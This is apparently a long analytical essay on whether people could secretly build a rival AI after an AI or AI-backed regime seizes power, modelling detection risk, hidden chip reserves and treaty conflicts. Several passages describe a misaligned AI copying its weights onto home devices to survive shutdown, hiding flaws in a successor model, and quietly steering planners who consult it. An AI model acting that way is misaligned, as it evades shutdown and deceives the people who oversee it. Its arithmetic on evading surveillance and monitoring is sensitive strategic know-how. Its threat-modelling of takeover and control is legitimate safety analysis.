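*Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) argues, against the usual view, that openness does not always produce more new ideas. Small, secretive teams in American security agencies conceived some radical inventions, and the paper uses a mathematical model to explain why. In an open agency, a manager may refuse even a small trial of a risky idea because he would share the blame if it went wrong. In a secretive agency, a researcher can run the trial without telling the manager and ask for approval only if it works. The manager may prefer not to know about the trial, even if checking would take no effort.

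Two examples are CORONA, an early American spy satellite, and MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to develop mind control, which caused a scandal when it became public in the 1970s. Secrecy protected both projects because it hides good and bad ideas alike from critics.

A counter-AI project would gain little from letting researchers hide bold ideas from their leaders, who would already have accepted enormous risks. But a researcher in a compartmentalised project could still give the model more freedom than colleagues had agreed to, and leaders who were short of time might choose not to ask about it.

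### Safety with few reviewers

Outside reviewers matter most when nobody knows in advance what to look for. In 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the risk that AI companies lose control of their models. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the reviewers had to justify each question in advance, and for months only a small group could see all the evidence. When they could talk to more colleagues, many new considerations came up. The reviewer who wrote the post concludes that anything less than full openness about research makes it harder to know whether people can trust an AI system. This reviewer has a professional interest in wider access, but the new considerations show how much a small, capable group can miss.

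Suppose each reviewer has an independent 5% chance of noticing a certain flaw. Ten reviewers would together have about a 40% chance of finding it, and a hundred would have about a 99% chance. A hidden team would have few people to spare for review, and they might share the same assumptions after working together for years. The team could not ask outsiders to test its model by attacking it. A member who tried to make the counter-AI secretly loyal to himself would also have fewer colleagues who might notice.

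*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists the checks that a closed AI project run by the US government would need. They include a board of technical experts with power to stop the project, separate teams for auditing and for monitoring risk, and a way for staff to object anonymously. The developers would also have to show that a model was safe before moving to the next stage. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that developers may not be able to rely on trial and error, because losing control of a more capable AI would be irreversible.

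A team of 50 could not staff all these safeguards, though a government could. An independent board would mean more people know the secret, and anonymity would give little protection in a team where everyone recognises everyone else's opinions. A project could still write down in advance which test results would make it stop. This takes very little effort and is easier to do before years of work make stopping painful.

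Secrecy also makes people hide accidents. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police took away medical records. The Soviet Union kept to this story for more than a decade, and some respected Western scientists found it plausible. President Yeltsin admitted the military's role in 1992, and scientists who later mapped the victims' movements found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

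The lie protected the weapons programme, but doctors had to treat patients without knowing the source of the disease. The people running a counter-AI project would have a similar reason to stay silent. If their model escaped from the site or behaved deceptively, warning outsiders would reveal the project, so the people at risk might learn of the danger too late.

Builders would also be in a hurry, because each month of testing gives the incumbent another month to search for them. At the 17% yearly detection hazard of the historical weapons programmes, a six-month delay for safety work reduces the project's chance of surviving by about 8%. If capture and a misaligned model are equally bad, the delay is worthwhile when it raises the chance that the model is aligned by at least a tenth, say from 50% to 55%. At a hazard of 40% a year, that chance would have to rise from 50% to about 61%. If a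 misaligned model is worse than capture, smaller improvements would justify the delay.

### Is a risky counter-AI better than none?

Haste, few reviewers and a starting model of doubtful origin make it more likely that the counter-AI would be misaligned. If the incumbent is misaligned, that is further evidence of the danger, because its developers probably had more staff, chips and time than a hidden project would, and they still failed to align it. One argument against attempting the project is that it would most likely be caught, and that even if it succeeded, it might only produce a second hostile AI, perhaps one with less reason than the first to keep people alive.

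The usual reply is that people with nothing left to lose should prefer a poor chance to none. Let an outcome in which an aligned counter-AI replaces the incumbent be worth 100, one in which a misaligned counter-AI wins be worth 0, and life under the present ruler be worth *V*. If the counter-AI has a chance *a* of being aligned and is sure to win once finished, finishing it improves the expected outcome when

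100 × *a* > *V*.

If the incumbent is about to kill everyone, *V* is close to 0 and almost any chance that the counter-AI is aligned is good enough. If *V* is 40, that chance must be above 40%. This leaves out punishment for a failed attempt, which would raise the required chance and matter most where life under the incumbent was still bearable.

The reply is therefore strongest against an AI that has its own robots and industry and no use for people. It is much weaker against a human dictatorship, which might soften or collapse by itself. An AI that still needs human workers falls in between. Life under it may be tolerable now but will probably get worse once robots can do the work, so waiting for better evidence would use up the time in which people could still act.

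People planning such a project are also likely to misjudge these numbers. Suppose ten groups independently consider building a counter-AI that would make things worse, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic group decides for everyone. Most of the people harmed by its mistake would be outside the project and unable to object because they wouldn't know about it.

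Builders could reduce the risk by limiting the AI to narrower tasks. A model that only checks computer code or proves theorems, with no control over equipment, can do much less harm if its aims are wrong, but it would also be much less useful against the AI already in power.

### Could AI workers make up the loss?

AI workers could replace some of the missing colleagues. They would need no housing, and the incumbent could not bribe them or threaten their families. At the ten copies per H100e assumed earlier, 500 of the example site's 10,000 H100e could run 5,000 copies. But the ten-copy figure was for an AI able to do any remote job, and a project that started from a stored open-weight model might have much weaker workers.

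The gain depends on how much of the work they can do. If AI does a share *s* of the work and does it *k* times as fast as people, while people do the rest at their old speed, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *k*).

If AI workers do half the work at ten times human speed, research goes about 1.8 times as fast. If they do 80% of the work at that speed, it goes about 3.6 times as fast. If people still do a fifth of the work, even infinitely fast AI workers could not make research more than five times as fast.

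AI workers also need chips for their experiments, which would compete with the training run for the site's fixed supply. Five thousand AI researchers would soon be waiting for their turn, though they could still help by choosing experiments more carefully and writing more efficient code.

AISI's hacking simulations show that AI systems are improving quickly at long technical tasks, but a hacker knows at once whether an attack has worked. Researchers often get no such signal, and one of the hardest things to check is whether a model's aims are good.

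Outsiders also struggle to check how AI companies do their research. METR's reviewers could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail, and the answers they did get were official statements. A company's account of how much research its AI systems do is therefore weaker evidence than an independent test.

AI workers would help less with safety than with speed. A thousand copies of one model have the same blind spots and would tend to miss the same flaws, so they would be less useful than a thousand independent reviewers. Several models from different developers would be better, if a project had them. If the model is misaligned, it might also hide flaws in its successor.

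People would also struggle to supervise so much work. If 5,000 copies worked around the clock for a team of 300, each person would have to watch about 17 copies, which together would do roughly 70 working weeks of research for each week the person worked. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that oversight grow as AI speeds up research, and that a board set firm limits on what AI systems may do without permission. A hidden project that followed this advice would lose some of the speed it had gained. If it ignored the advice, the AI workers might finish the counter-AI sooner, but the people building it would understand it less.

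## Hiding chips, models and expertise before control is lost

Buying chips, recruiting engineers and collecting data are dangerous once an AI in power is watching, so people might do these things beforehand. A government or private group could store AI chips, trained models, training text and technical documents, and keep a team that knew how to use them. If an AI later took control, the team could begin work without any large purchase. Stored chips also use no electricity and give off no heat until someone switches them on.

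Such a reserve would matter most under Incumbent 3, because people might then have no other hardware, and least under a human government that ruled only part of the world.

### What researchers have proposed

Nobody seems to have published a full proposal for a hidden reserve of chips, models and expertise. Research on loss of control mostly covers the period when people can still win. Gruetzemacher offers a response plan only for cases where people could still regain control. For cases where they could not, he recommends security work in advance, such as fitting power stations with physical shutdown switches that no hacker can bypass, so that fewer situations become hopeless. A reserve would be a plan for when that work had failed.

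He does describe a misaligned AI keeping a backup of itself. An AI that expected people to shut it down might split its weights among many home computers and phones and leave a small program to read the news. When the program found that people had relaxed their emergency measures, it would restart the AI. People hiding from an incumbent AI would find this harder, because they would need to store chips and keep a team as well as a model.

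In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three options the United States could use alone and quickly against an AI that had spread around the world. One was to explode nuclear weapons in space to send out electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Covering even a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses might take 150 explosions, ordinary buildings would weaken the effect, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. Another was to try to shut down the internet by seizing the servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numeric addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run these servers have their headquarters in the United States. But copies of the address records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numeric addresses directly.

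The third option is a specialised AI. One version, a "hunter/killer AI", resembles a counter-AI and would spread through computer networks, find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. The hunter would have to be free enough to beat an unconstrained opponent and still obey people, and he suspects that no system could do both. Its main advantage would be access to whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find computing power on scattered machines, but after a takeover the incumbent would have the data centres.

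Vermeer recommends that governments plan with their partners before a crisis, but he does not suggest storing chips or models for use after a defeat. Other work from RAND, the American research organisation that published his paper, also favours early preparation. Gruetzemacher says that Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) emphasise organisational readiness and coordination in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry resilient enough that the country does not need to win a race to advanced AI. They borrow the idea from Cold War nuclear strategy, and the opponents they have in mind are other states.

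### Stay-behind networks in Cold War Europe

The nearest historical parallel is the stay-behind network. After the Second World War, American, British and West European intelligence services secretly recruited civilians who would stay behind if the Soviet army occupied their country. These recruits would gather information, help people escape and sabotage the occupiers. The services trained them in advance and hid radios, weapons and explosives for them.

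Italy's network, Gladio, grew out of a 1956 agreement between Italian military intelligence and the CIA. The government later listed 622 members and 139 hidden stores. Police found one store by accident in 1972, and military intelligence then recovered all but 12 of the others. The network stayed secret until 1990, when Felice Casson, a magistrate investigating a car bombing, found documents about it in the military intelligence archives. Prime Minister Giulio Andreotti confirmed its existence that October, and other European governments soon admitted to similar networks.

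These groups were easier to hide because they were small and most members had little to do for years. Governments could also block awkward questions. Some equipment stayed hidden even longer than the networks. In 1996 the United States gave Austria a list of 79 stores that American services had buried there in the 1950s without telling the Austrian government.

The Soviet invasion never came, so nobody knows whether the networks would have survived one. As with the Manhattan Project, Soviet intelligence may have known about them before the public did. Most importantly for a reserve, Gladio was exposed through old paperwork, which an occupying army could have captured and read in 1970.

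### A bunker and a seed vault

Between 1959 and 1962 the American government built a bunker under a new wing of the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia, so that Congress could keep meeting after a nuclear attack. For three decades, staff posing as the hotel's television repairmen kept it ready by replacing food, medicine and filters. Some local people had guessed its purpose from the size of the excavation, but the secret held nationally until the journalist Ted Gup described the bunker in the Washington Post in May 1992. The builders had not designed it to survive a direct hit, so its safety depended on nobody targeting it. The government closed it soon after the article.

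The Greenbrier bunker stayed useful because people worked on it constantly, and any of them could have revealed it. A reserve of chips would have the same problem. Stored equipment that nobody touches is easier to hide but may not work when people need it.

Norway's Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which opened in 2008, operates openly. It keeps more than a million frozen duplicate seed samples from collections around the world inside a mountain in the Arctic. In 2015 a research centre that had lost access to its collection in Aleppo during the Syrian civil war made the first withdrawal. It grew the seeds in Lebanon and Morocco and later sent fresh ones back. Openness helped the vault because collections everywhere knew how to deposit and withdraw seeds. Meltwater entered the access tunnel in 2016 without reaching the seeds, and the Norwegian government could repair the entrance in public.

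The vault protects the seeds against war, accidents and neglect, but not against an opponent who wanted to destroy them, because anyone can look up where they are.

### How a reserve loses its value

**Weights and documents** last longest. In 2020 the software company GitHub stored 21 terabytes of public computer code in a former coal mine on Svalbard, on 186 reels of film that its makers expect to last for centuries. At that density, the weights of Llama 3 70B would fit on two reels. Magnetic tape can also stay usable for decades if the archive still has a machine that can read it.

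A stored model does not degrade, but it falls behind newer ones. At the growth rates given earlier for training compute (4.5 times a year) and efficiency (2.8 times a year), the effective training compute of the newest models grows about 13 times a year. If a model was the best in the world when it was stored, the newest models two years later would have about 160 times its effective training compute. The stored model could still teach, write code and help with research, but its knowledge of software flaws would be badly out of date.

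A model trained several years before a takeover is less likely than a newer one to contain anything the incumbent planted, or to have learned from text the incumbent wrote. The newer model would be more capable, but weights take up so little storage that the builders could keep both.

**Chips** wear slowly in storage. They become less useful mainly because a fixed number of them makes up a shrinking share of the world's growing stock. If computing per watt keeps improving 1.6-fold a year, a site with five-year-old chips would need about ten times as much power to do the same work as a site with new chips. The owners would also have to store the matching drivers and firmware that the chips need.

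**People** are the least durable part of the reserve. If a team of 30 replaced three members a year, 60 people would know about the reserve after ten years. At the Los Alamos rate, the team would have a 26% chance of acquiring at least one spy in that time, before it had built anything. Engineers who stopped working on large models would forget details and miss new methods. Those who kept jobs at AI companies would stay skilled, but an incumbent that took over those companies would know these engineers well. Manuals could replace only part of this skill, because engineers, like the Soviet weapons scientists, learn much of it by practice.

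Owners could slow the decay by renewing the reserve, but each delivery might attract attention. If outsiders had a 2% chance of noticing each delivery, the chance of discovery within ten years would be 18% with yearly deliveries and 55% with quarterly ones.

### Searching the old world's records

Preparing early avoids having an incumbent watch the purchases as they happen, but the records remain. The incumbent would inherit bank transfers, customs forms, emails, phone locations, personnel files and government budgets from before the takeover, and could search them for anything that now looked suspicious.

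East Germany's spies in the West were careful for years, but their safety depended on an archive that their own side lost control of. In 1990, after the Communist government had fallen, officers of the foreign intelligence service were allowed to destroy most of their files. But the CIA had obtained microfilmed copies of the service's card index, later known as the Rosenholz files, which helped investigators identify the spies.

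A reserve of 10,000 H100s would have cost about $250 million. Someone would have approved the money, a supplier would have recorded the chips, and several engineers might have changed jobs at about the same time. Before a takeover, nobody would have much reason to compare these records. Afterwards the incumbent could compare them, and might use the three independent kinds of record to identify one organisation among a million, as with the three cues in the earlier example of a search for buildings.

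Records have gaps, however. Many shops erase camera footage after a few weeks, and analysts have not traced about a million AI chips to an owner. A reserve would account for only 1% of those. Old records also show only where something used to be, so searching them would work poorly if the last relevant record was ten years old and better if deliveries had continued until the takeover. But American banks must keep many records for at least five years, and intelligence agencies keep some for much longer. Interrogation could fill other gaps, because most people who planned a recent reserve would still be alive.

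These gaps would help people most under Incumbent 1, because a new dictatorship might take years to combine its predecessors' archives, while a misaligned AI with millions of copies could read nearly everything within weeks.

### An AI that already knows

The incumbent might not need to search for the reserve, because it could have learned of the plan before it took power. A misaligned AI could work inside an organisation for years while its developers believed it was aligned. If officials used it to draft a budget, compare suppliers or summarise a meeting about the reserve, it would know the plan from the beginning.

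Experts already use AI for closely related work. Vermeer acknowledges that an OpenAI model wrote the first draft of his summary, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* credits language models for help with background research and drafting. This did no harm because both texts were meant for publication, but using AI to plan a secret reserve would be disastrous because it would disclose the plan to an AI.

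Planners could ban AI from the project and work on paper. This would be slower, and hard to do completely because AI systems may also handle the organisation's payroll, purchasing or security. One person's careless question to a chatbot could also reveal the project.

An AI that knew about the reserve might keep quiet and recommend a supplier it expected to control, or a model secretly loyal to it. It could also leave the reserve alone, as German intelligence left the Dutch resistance network running, because leaders who believed they had a fallback might put less effort into preventing a takeover.

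### The conflict with AI agreements

To other governments, a hidden reserve of chips, models and expertise would look like a secret AI project. They could see only that chips were missing, buildings were guarded and engineers had stopped publishing, and they could not confirm that the owners meant to keep the reserve for use after a catastrophe.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban keeping more than 16 H100e of AI chips (about $500,000 of hardware) together outside monitored facilities, even if the chips aren't connected. A secret reserve of 10,000 H100e would break this rule, at 625 times the limit.

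The draft would also ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Adapting an open-weight model with 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount assumed earlier for the example site, would exceed the second limit tenfold. Under the draft, unauthorised development beyond its limits would be presumed to aim at superintelligence, so the owners could not defend themselves by explaining their motives. Member states could respond with sanctions and, if those failed, with more forceful action to disrupt the project.

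The draft requires states to track down existing chips as well as new ones, on the expectation that China and the United States will each assume the other is hiding chips. The discovery of one hidden reserve would confirm that suspicion, and both sides might then build more of them.

A successful monitoring system would also help an AI that took power anyway, because the AI would inherit up-to-date records of the chips and of many of the people able to use them. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research it is meant to stop, and proposes checking on them through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers.

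A simple calculation shows how to weigh these effects. Let *P* be the chance of a takeover with an agreement and no reserve, and let *r* be the chance that a reserve would allow people to recover from one. If the reserve weakens the agreement and raises the chance of a takeover to *P′*, people are better off with it only when

*P′* × (1 − *r*) < *P*.

Suppose *P* is 10%. A reserve with a 5% chance of working is worthwhile only if the risk of a takeover stays below about 10.5%. One with a 30% chance of working would justify an increase to about 14%. The first case seems more realistic because a reserve could fail in many ways, and in that case even slight damage to an agreement would outweigh the benefit.

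No such agreement exists, and the draft says the political will for one is lacking. A reserve built today would therefore break no treaty of this kind. But if states later agreed to register their chips, the reserve's owners would have to declare it or violate the agreement from the start.

Theft and misuse also belong in *P′*. A reserve of chips, capable models and people trained to act without public approval would be very useful to someone planning a coup. Its models might have fewer safeguards than commercial ones because their builders wanted them to fight. Italians have argued since 1990 over whether members of Gladio had links to right-wing terrorism. Switzerland's stay-behind organisation, P-26, had about 400 members when a parliamentary inquiry exposed it in 1990. The inquiry objected that P-26 lacked an adequate legal basis and political control, and that its plans allowed for activation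 after an internal upheaval as well as a foreign invasion.

A reserve against AI would raise the same question of who may decide to use it. Its team might believe a false report that an AI had seized the government, or might treat an elected government's heavy use of AI as a takeover. If the rules required a government order, an AI that really had seized the government could withhold it.

### Declared reserves under joint guard

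Governments could avoid part of this conflict by declaring a reserve and guarding it together. The IAEA already has a reserve of nuclear fuel, and since 2019 it has held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which member states can buy if their normal supply fails. The stock is meant to give countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants. A shared stock of chips and models might likewise give each government less reason to hide one.

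| | Hidden reserve | Declared reserve under joint guard | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with agreements on chips | Breaks them | Could comply | Not covered by chip limits |
| Risk of misuse by its owners | High, with few outside checks | Lower if several states must approve its use | Anyone can use them |
| What an incumbent knows at first | Perhaps nothing | Location, size and staff | Which models exist, but not every copy |
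| Most useful | After a complete takeover | While people still control some territory | At any time, for people with hardware |

Several proposals would supply parts of a declared reserve. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a data centre whose use outsiders can fully verify. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities meant to protect trained models against the most capable states, with strictly separated systems and hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. These facilities are designed for running models, but similar protection would make a stored model harder to steal.

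Joint control also needs partners with enough skill to check one another. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized powers build advanced models together, because the United States and China control most of the world's AI compute. The partnership's purpose would be economic and political, but it could also leave several governments with their own models and trained staff. Those models would be less likely to share hidden faults with the leading companies' models.

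A declared reserve might discourage a takeover. Gruetzemacher argues that human preparation makes a takeover harder for an AI to plan, which could deter it from trying. This works only if the AI knows about the preparation and believes in it. A completely secret reserve would have no deterrent effect, although an AI that suspected one existed might be more cautious.

Declaring the sites of a joint reserve would show the incumbent AI where to strike. A misaligned AI with its own robots would probably seize or destroy every declared site at the start. It would have more trouble if several countries guarded separate sites and it did not yet control them all. A joint reserve is therefore useful mainly in a contested or partial takeover, when guards can still refuse orders and Vermeer's hunter/killer AI would have data centres to run on.

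States sometimes declare how many weapons they have but hide their locations. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their submarine-launched missiles but kept the locations of submarines on patrol secret. The same compromise would be difficult with chips. According to the draft agreement, inspectors cannot check how chips are being used unless they know where the chips are, because remote checks are still at an early stage.

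Weights and documents would be easier to reconcile with an agreement. They take up almost no space, they cannot train anything by themselves, and people around the world already hold copies of the leading open-weight models. But a thief needs only one copy of a private model, and its owners might never notice the theft.

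## Whether a hidden project could finish in time

People who had stored chips and models before a takeover would save months or years, but they would still have to build and test a rival AI while the AI in power searched for them. Their chances of finishing depend on how long the work takes and how likely they are to be discovered each year.

### The chance of staying hidden

Let *h* be the yearly detection hazard. If *h* never changes, the chance of lasting *T* years is

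(1 − *h*)ᵀ.

At an annual hazard of 30%, a project has a 17% chance of lasting five years and a 3% chance of lasting ten. In the table below, the 17% annual hazard comes from the nine secret weapons programmes, and the other hazards are assumptions.

| Hazard per year | Hidden after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Time until discovery is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
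| 10% | 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 6.6 years |
| 17% | 83% | 69% | 39% | 16% | 3.7 years |
| 30% | 70% | 49% | 17% | 3% | 1.9 years |
| 60% | 40% | 16% | 1% | 0.01% | 9 months |
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 0.001% | Almost none | 4 months |

Nobody knows a counter-AI project's yearly chance of being discovered, and this uncertainty makes long projects more likely to stay hidden than the average risk would suggest. Suppose half of all projects face a 10% chance each year and the other half 50%. The average is 30%, and if every project faced that risk, 17% would stay hidden for five years. With the split, 31% would, and about 95% of those would come from the lower-risk half. Builders who had lasted that long could therefore feel somewhat safer, unless the incumbent had found them and was leaving them alone, as the Germans did with the Dutch resistance network.

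### Is there a best size?

More chips shorten the work but make the site easier to find. Doubling the chips halves the time a long training run takes, so it lowers the total risk of discovery as long as the risk per year less than doubles. At a small site, most of the risk probably comes from people and purchases, and a few hundred more chips hardly change it. Above roughly 10 megawatts, heat and power use begin to reveal the site, and the risk probably grows faster than the number of chips.

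At the example site of 10,000 H100e, adapting an open-weight model takes about five weeks of computing, including experiments. Training a new model takes eight months with 10²⁵ FLOP and nearly seven years with 10²⁶ FLOP. Sites with more or fewer chips take proportionally less or more time. Every project also needs one year for setup and safety testing, however many chips it has. All these figures are assumptions, though the computing times follow from the earlier estimates.

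| Site (H100e) | Assumed hazard per year | Chance of finishing an adapted model | New model, 10²⁵ FLOP | New model, 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15% | 72% | 29% | Below 0.01% |
| 3,000 | 20% | 74% | 49% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 30% | 68% | 55% | 6% |
| 30,000 | 60% | 39% | 33% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 95% | 5% | 4% | 0.7% |

Under these assumptions, the best size for a hidden project grows with the job, from about 3,000 H100e for an adapted model to about 10,000 for the new models. But the choice of job matters much more than size. Missing the best size by a factor of three usually lowers a project's chance of success by a few percentage points, while a project that trains with 10²⁶ FLOP has a poor chance at any size.

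If the incumbent were better at searching for sites of every size, the best size would stay the same but the chances would fall quickly. If the risk doubled at every moment, each chance in the table would be squared, so 74% would become 55%, 55% would become 30% and 6% would become 0.4%.

The table leaves out the danger of buying the chips, and including it would favour smaller sites. Better training methods would have the opposite effect, mostly for the largest job.

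Allowing only one year for setup and safety testing may be the most generous assumption. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarizes an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment even in ten years. He is talking about superintelligence, and a weaker counter-AI might need much less work. But if safety work took ten years, the chance of finishing an adapted model at the 3,000-H100e site would fall from 74% to about 10%.

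### The covert project in *AI 2040*

The closest published analysis is the AI Futures Project's work on how China might cheat on the agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which appeared in July 2026. The project estimates that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, an 80% range according to a comment under *Plan A*.

In one branch of the scenario, China builds a covert project under a hydroelectric dam with about 500,000 H100e. That is 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of which is used for AI research. This share is towards the low end of the range. The team's median estimate of what China could divert is three times as large, at 1.5 million H100e.

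In the scenario, the project has a less than 10% chance of success, according to a passage that a reader quotes in a comment on AI Futures Project's website. To win, the project has to stay hidden and make fast enough progress, and the team expects the progress alone to take more than a decade. Even if the project were certain to succeed technically, a 21% chance of being discovered each year would bring its odds below 10% over ten years. That is only slightly above the yearly rate of 17% for the weapons programmes.

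In the scenario, the agreement's pause takes full effect in early 2030, and an unrestricted race would produce superintelligence in 2031. Yet the covert project seemed to need until about 2043 to match top human experts and until 2044 to reach superintelligence. One reader found this baffling and asked why a secret project would need more than ten years to do what the open race would do in one, especially since the covert team could read the research that the agreement requires companies to publish.

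A member of the team replied that progress depends heavily on compute, and that the covert project would have far less of it than an ordinary one. He accepted that some algorithmic progress would leak to the project. A secret team could copy a better algorithm but not a data centre, which is a main reason the plan lets legal projects advance by using more chips while holding back algorithmic improvements.

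The team's own estimates make the long delay fairly plausible. It thinks that ten times less research compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, go about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Suppose the leading open project used 20 million H100e, a fifth of the compute for research. The covert project would have one fortieth of that, and the slowdown would be

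6^(log₁₀ 40) ≈ 18.

One year of work in the open race would then take the covert project about 18 years, with a range of 7 to 28. Published research would shorten this. The one-fifth figure is an assumption, and the calculation extrapolates from an estimate for a tenfold difference to a fortyfold one. AI Futures Project also says the estimate is uncertain, mainly because nobody is sure how fast AI software is improving now.

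By the same rule, the example site would need about 370 years, with a range of roughly 60 to 960. These numbers should not be taken literally, but they show that a site of 10,000 H100e could not hope to repeat the incumbent's progress on its own, though it could train a model of a kind that others had already designed.

Other readers thought the team was too confident. One pointed out that 1.5 million H100e could perform as many operations as more than a million human brains, and worried that a secret project could find a way to raise simulated minds at high speed. The reply was that this figure does not account for detection, and that the plan depends on keeping powerful algorithms scarce. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement noted that if someone found a far more efficient algorithm anyway, the spare chips the plan allows would make that algorithm more dangerous.

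Another critic argued that odds of success below 10% would not discourage China from a covert project, because an agreement that slowed the United States would already be a success for China and the project would be an extra chance. But people hiding from an incumbent AI gain nothing unless their project works, and they may be killed if it fails.

Some readers thought the team worried too much. One put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project above 70%, at least in a world where governments feared AI enough to dismantle the chip industry. He expected bombing to follow. He also thought most of the project's chips would break after about five years, sooner than Meta's failure rates suggest.

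### Why an incumbent is a harder opponent

The covert project in *AI 2040* has a state behind it and 50 times as many chips as the example site, and its competitors have agreed to slow down. An incumbent has made no such agreement, so a counter-AI that would have been strong enough when work on it began might be far too weak when it was finished.

The incumbent might still choose to improve slowly. If a misaligned AI trained a more capable successor, the successor might not share its aims, which is the same problem its own developers failed to solve. It might prefer to add copies of itself and more machines instead. Slower improvement would help a hidden project, but the builders could not count on it. A human ruler with obedient AI systems would have less reason to hesitate.

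Kokotajlo says Chinese AI progress largely follows American progress, so he expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China too. A hidden project would depend on other people's work at least as much, and an incumbent could stop that work completely.

*AI 2040* also expects monitoring to improve. By 2040, it expects reliable lie detectors, and ways of checking what an AI system is doing without revealing private data, to make it possible to be very confident that no covert project exists. Without these tools, it still considers a project of that size very likely to be discovered, but is less certain. An incumbent AI could develop the same tools sooner and use them without anyone's consent.

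Better surveillance matters most to projects that start late. If the risk of discovery for the 3,000-H100e site started at 20% a year and doubled every year after the takeover, a group that began adapting an open-weight model on the day of the takeover would have a 61% chance of finishing 16 months later. Starting three years later would cut that chance to 2%. The doubling is an assumption, but if surveillance improves at anything like this speed, most of the opportunity lies in the first year or two.

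A treaty may also collapse before a secret project succeeds. Astral Codex Ten describes this as the main danger of moving too slowly under *AI 2040*, and notes that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The START treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades but ended in 2026. People hiding from a human dictatorship could hope for a similar collapse because dictators die and regimes split, but an AI that keeps copies of itself need not die.

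More energy-efficient hardware could improve a hidden project's chances. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's site expects analogue chips, which use physical processes to do calculations directly, to start coming into wider use between 2030 and 2035. He thinks they might run today's largest models on 20 watts. This is one person's forecast about running models, which is easier than training them. An incumbent that made the chips could also decide who received them.

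### The moment of leaving concealment

The builders of a counter-AI have to keep hiding after they finish training it, while the model begins to act. North Korea could announce its nuclear weapons and expect other countries to hesitate to attack, but a few hundred people with a trained model on 10,000 chips have nothing comparable to threaten with.

To be more than an adviser, the model has to send messages, enter other computers, move money or direct people, and all of these can reveal where it is. Suppose that acting makes the risk of discovery at the example site ten times as high as during the building years. The project would then have a 74% chance of staying hidden for a month and a 41% chance of staying hidden for three months. A plan that needs a year of this activity would have about a 3% chance of staying hidden long enough.

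The critic who expected bombing made a similar point about secret AI projects in general. He thought an AI capable of building invincible weapons in a basement would be a disaster, but a more ordinary one would first have to build robots, chips and drones, which people would notice and destroy in a world without much advanced industry. He worried more about the world described in *AI 2040*, where a smarter secret AI could try to take over existing data centres and robots.

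The same reasoning applies to a counter-AI. It could not build an industry in secret, so any open contest would probably begin with it trying to take over the incumbent's machines. It would gain more from this if the incumbent had automated more. But the incumbent would expect the attempt, and would know its own systems much better than people in hiding could. The builders might also struggle to keep the counter-AI obedient, as Vermeer warned.

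Some uses of the counter-AI require much less time in the open. If the incumbent ruled in secret, the counter-AI might help people collect proof of this, which would still be useful after the incumbent found the site. The incumbent's control of the networks would make the proof hard to spread, and many people might not believe it. Against a government that ruled only part of the world, the builders could hand the finished model to another country, which could protect it and give it more chips. In both cases the counter-AI would not have to defeat the incumbent by itself, so a weaker model might be enough.

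For most projects, an adapted open-weight model is the option they are most likely to finish, but also the least able to challenge an incumbent openly. A model strong enough to do that would take years to build, and the incumbent would probably find the site first.

### The three incumbents compared

The next table adjusts the earlier hazards for each kind of incumbent. It leaves them unchanged for a human government that rules through AI and has recently taken power. At every moment, a project's risk of discovery is four times as high under Incumbent 2, a misaligned AI that still needs human workers, and 30 times as high under Incumbent 3, which has its own robots and industry. No measurement supports these multipliers. The first represents a searcher that can read every message but relies on people to inspect buildings, and the second represents one that can also send machines everywhere.

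| Incumbent | Assumed risk | Time until discovery of the example site is as likely as not | Adapted model, 3,000 H100e | New model (10²⁵ FLOP), 10,000 H100e | New model (10²⁶ FLOP), 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human government | 1× | 1.9 years | 74% | 55% | 6% |
| 2. AI that needs workers | 4× | 6 months | 30% | 9% | Below 0.01% |
| 3. AI with its own industry | 30× | 24 days | 0.01% | Almost none | Almost none |

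Under Incumbent 1, a project with a 55% chance of training its model and a 41% chance of surviving three months of activity would do both about 23% of the time. The plan also requires the model to be aligned and to win. If the model had a 50% chance of being aligned and a 20% chance of winning, the whole plan would succeed about 2% of the time. Under Incumbent 2, the same plan would succeed in roughly one case in 4,000.

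A project might escape a human government more easily than the table suggests. If the government did not control the whole world, the project could move abroad, where it would face foreign spies but no hostile police. Another state might also build a rival openly. The numbers look much worse for people under a government that ruled everywhere and had already spent ten years improving its surveillance.

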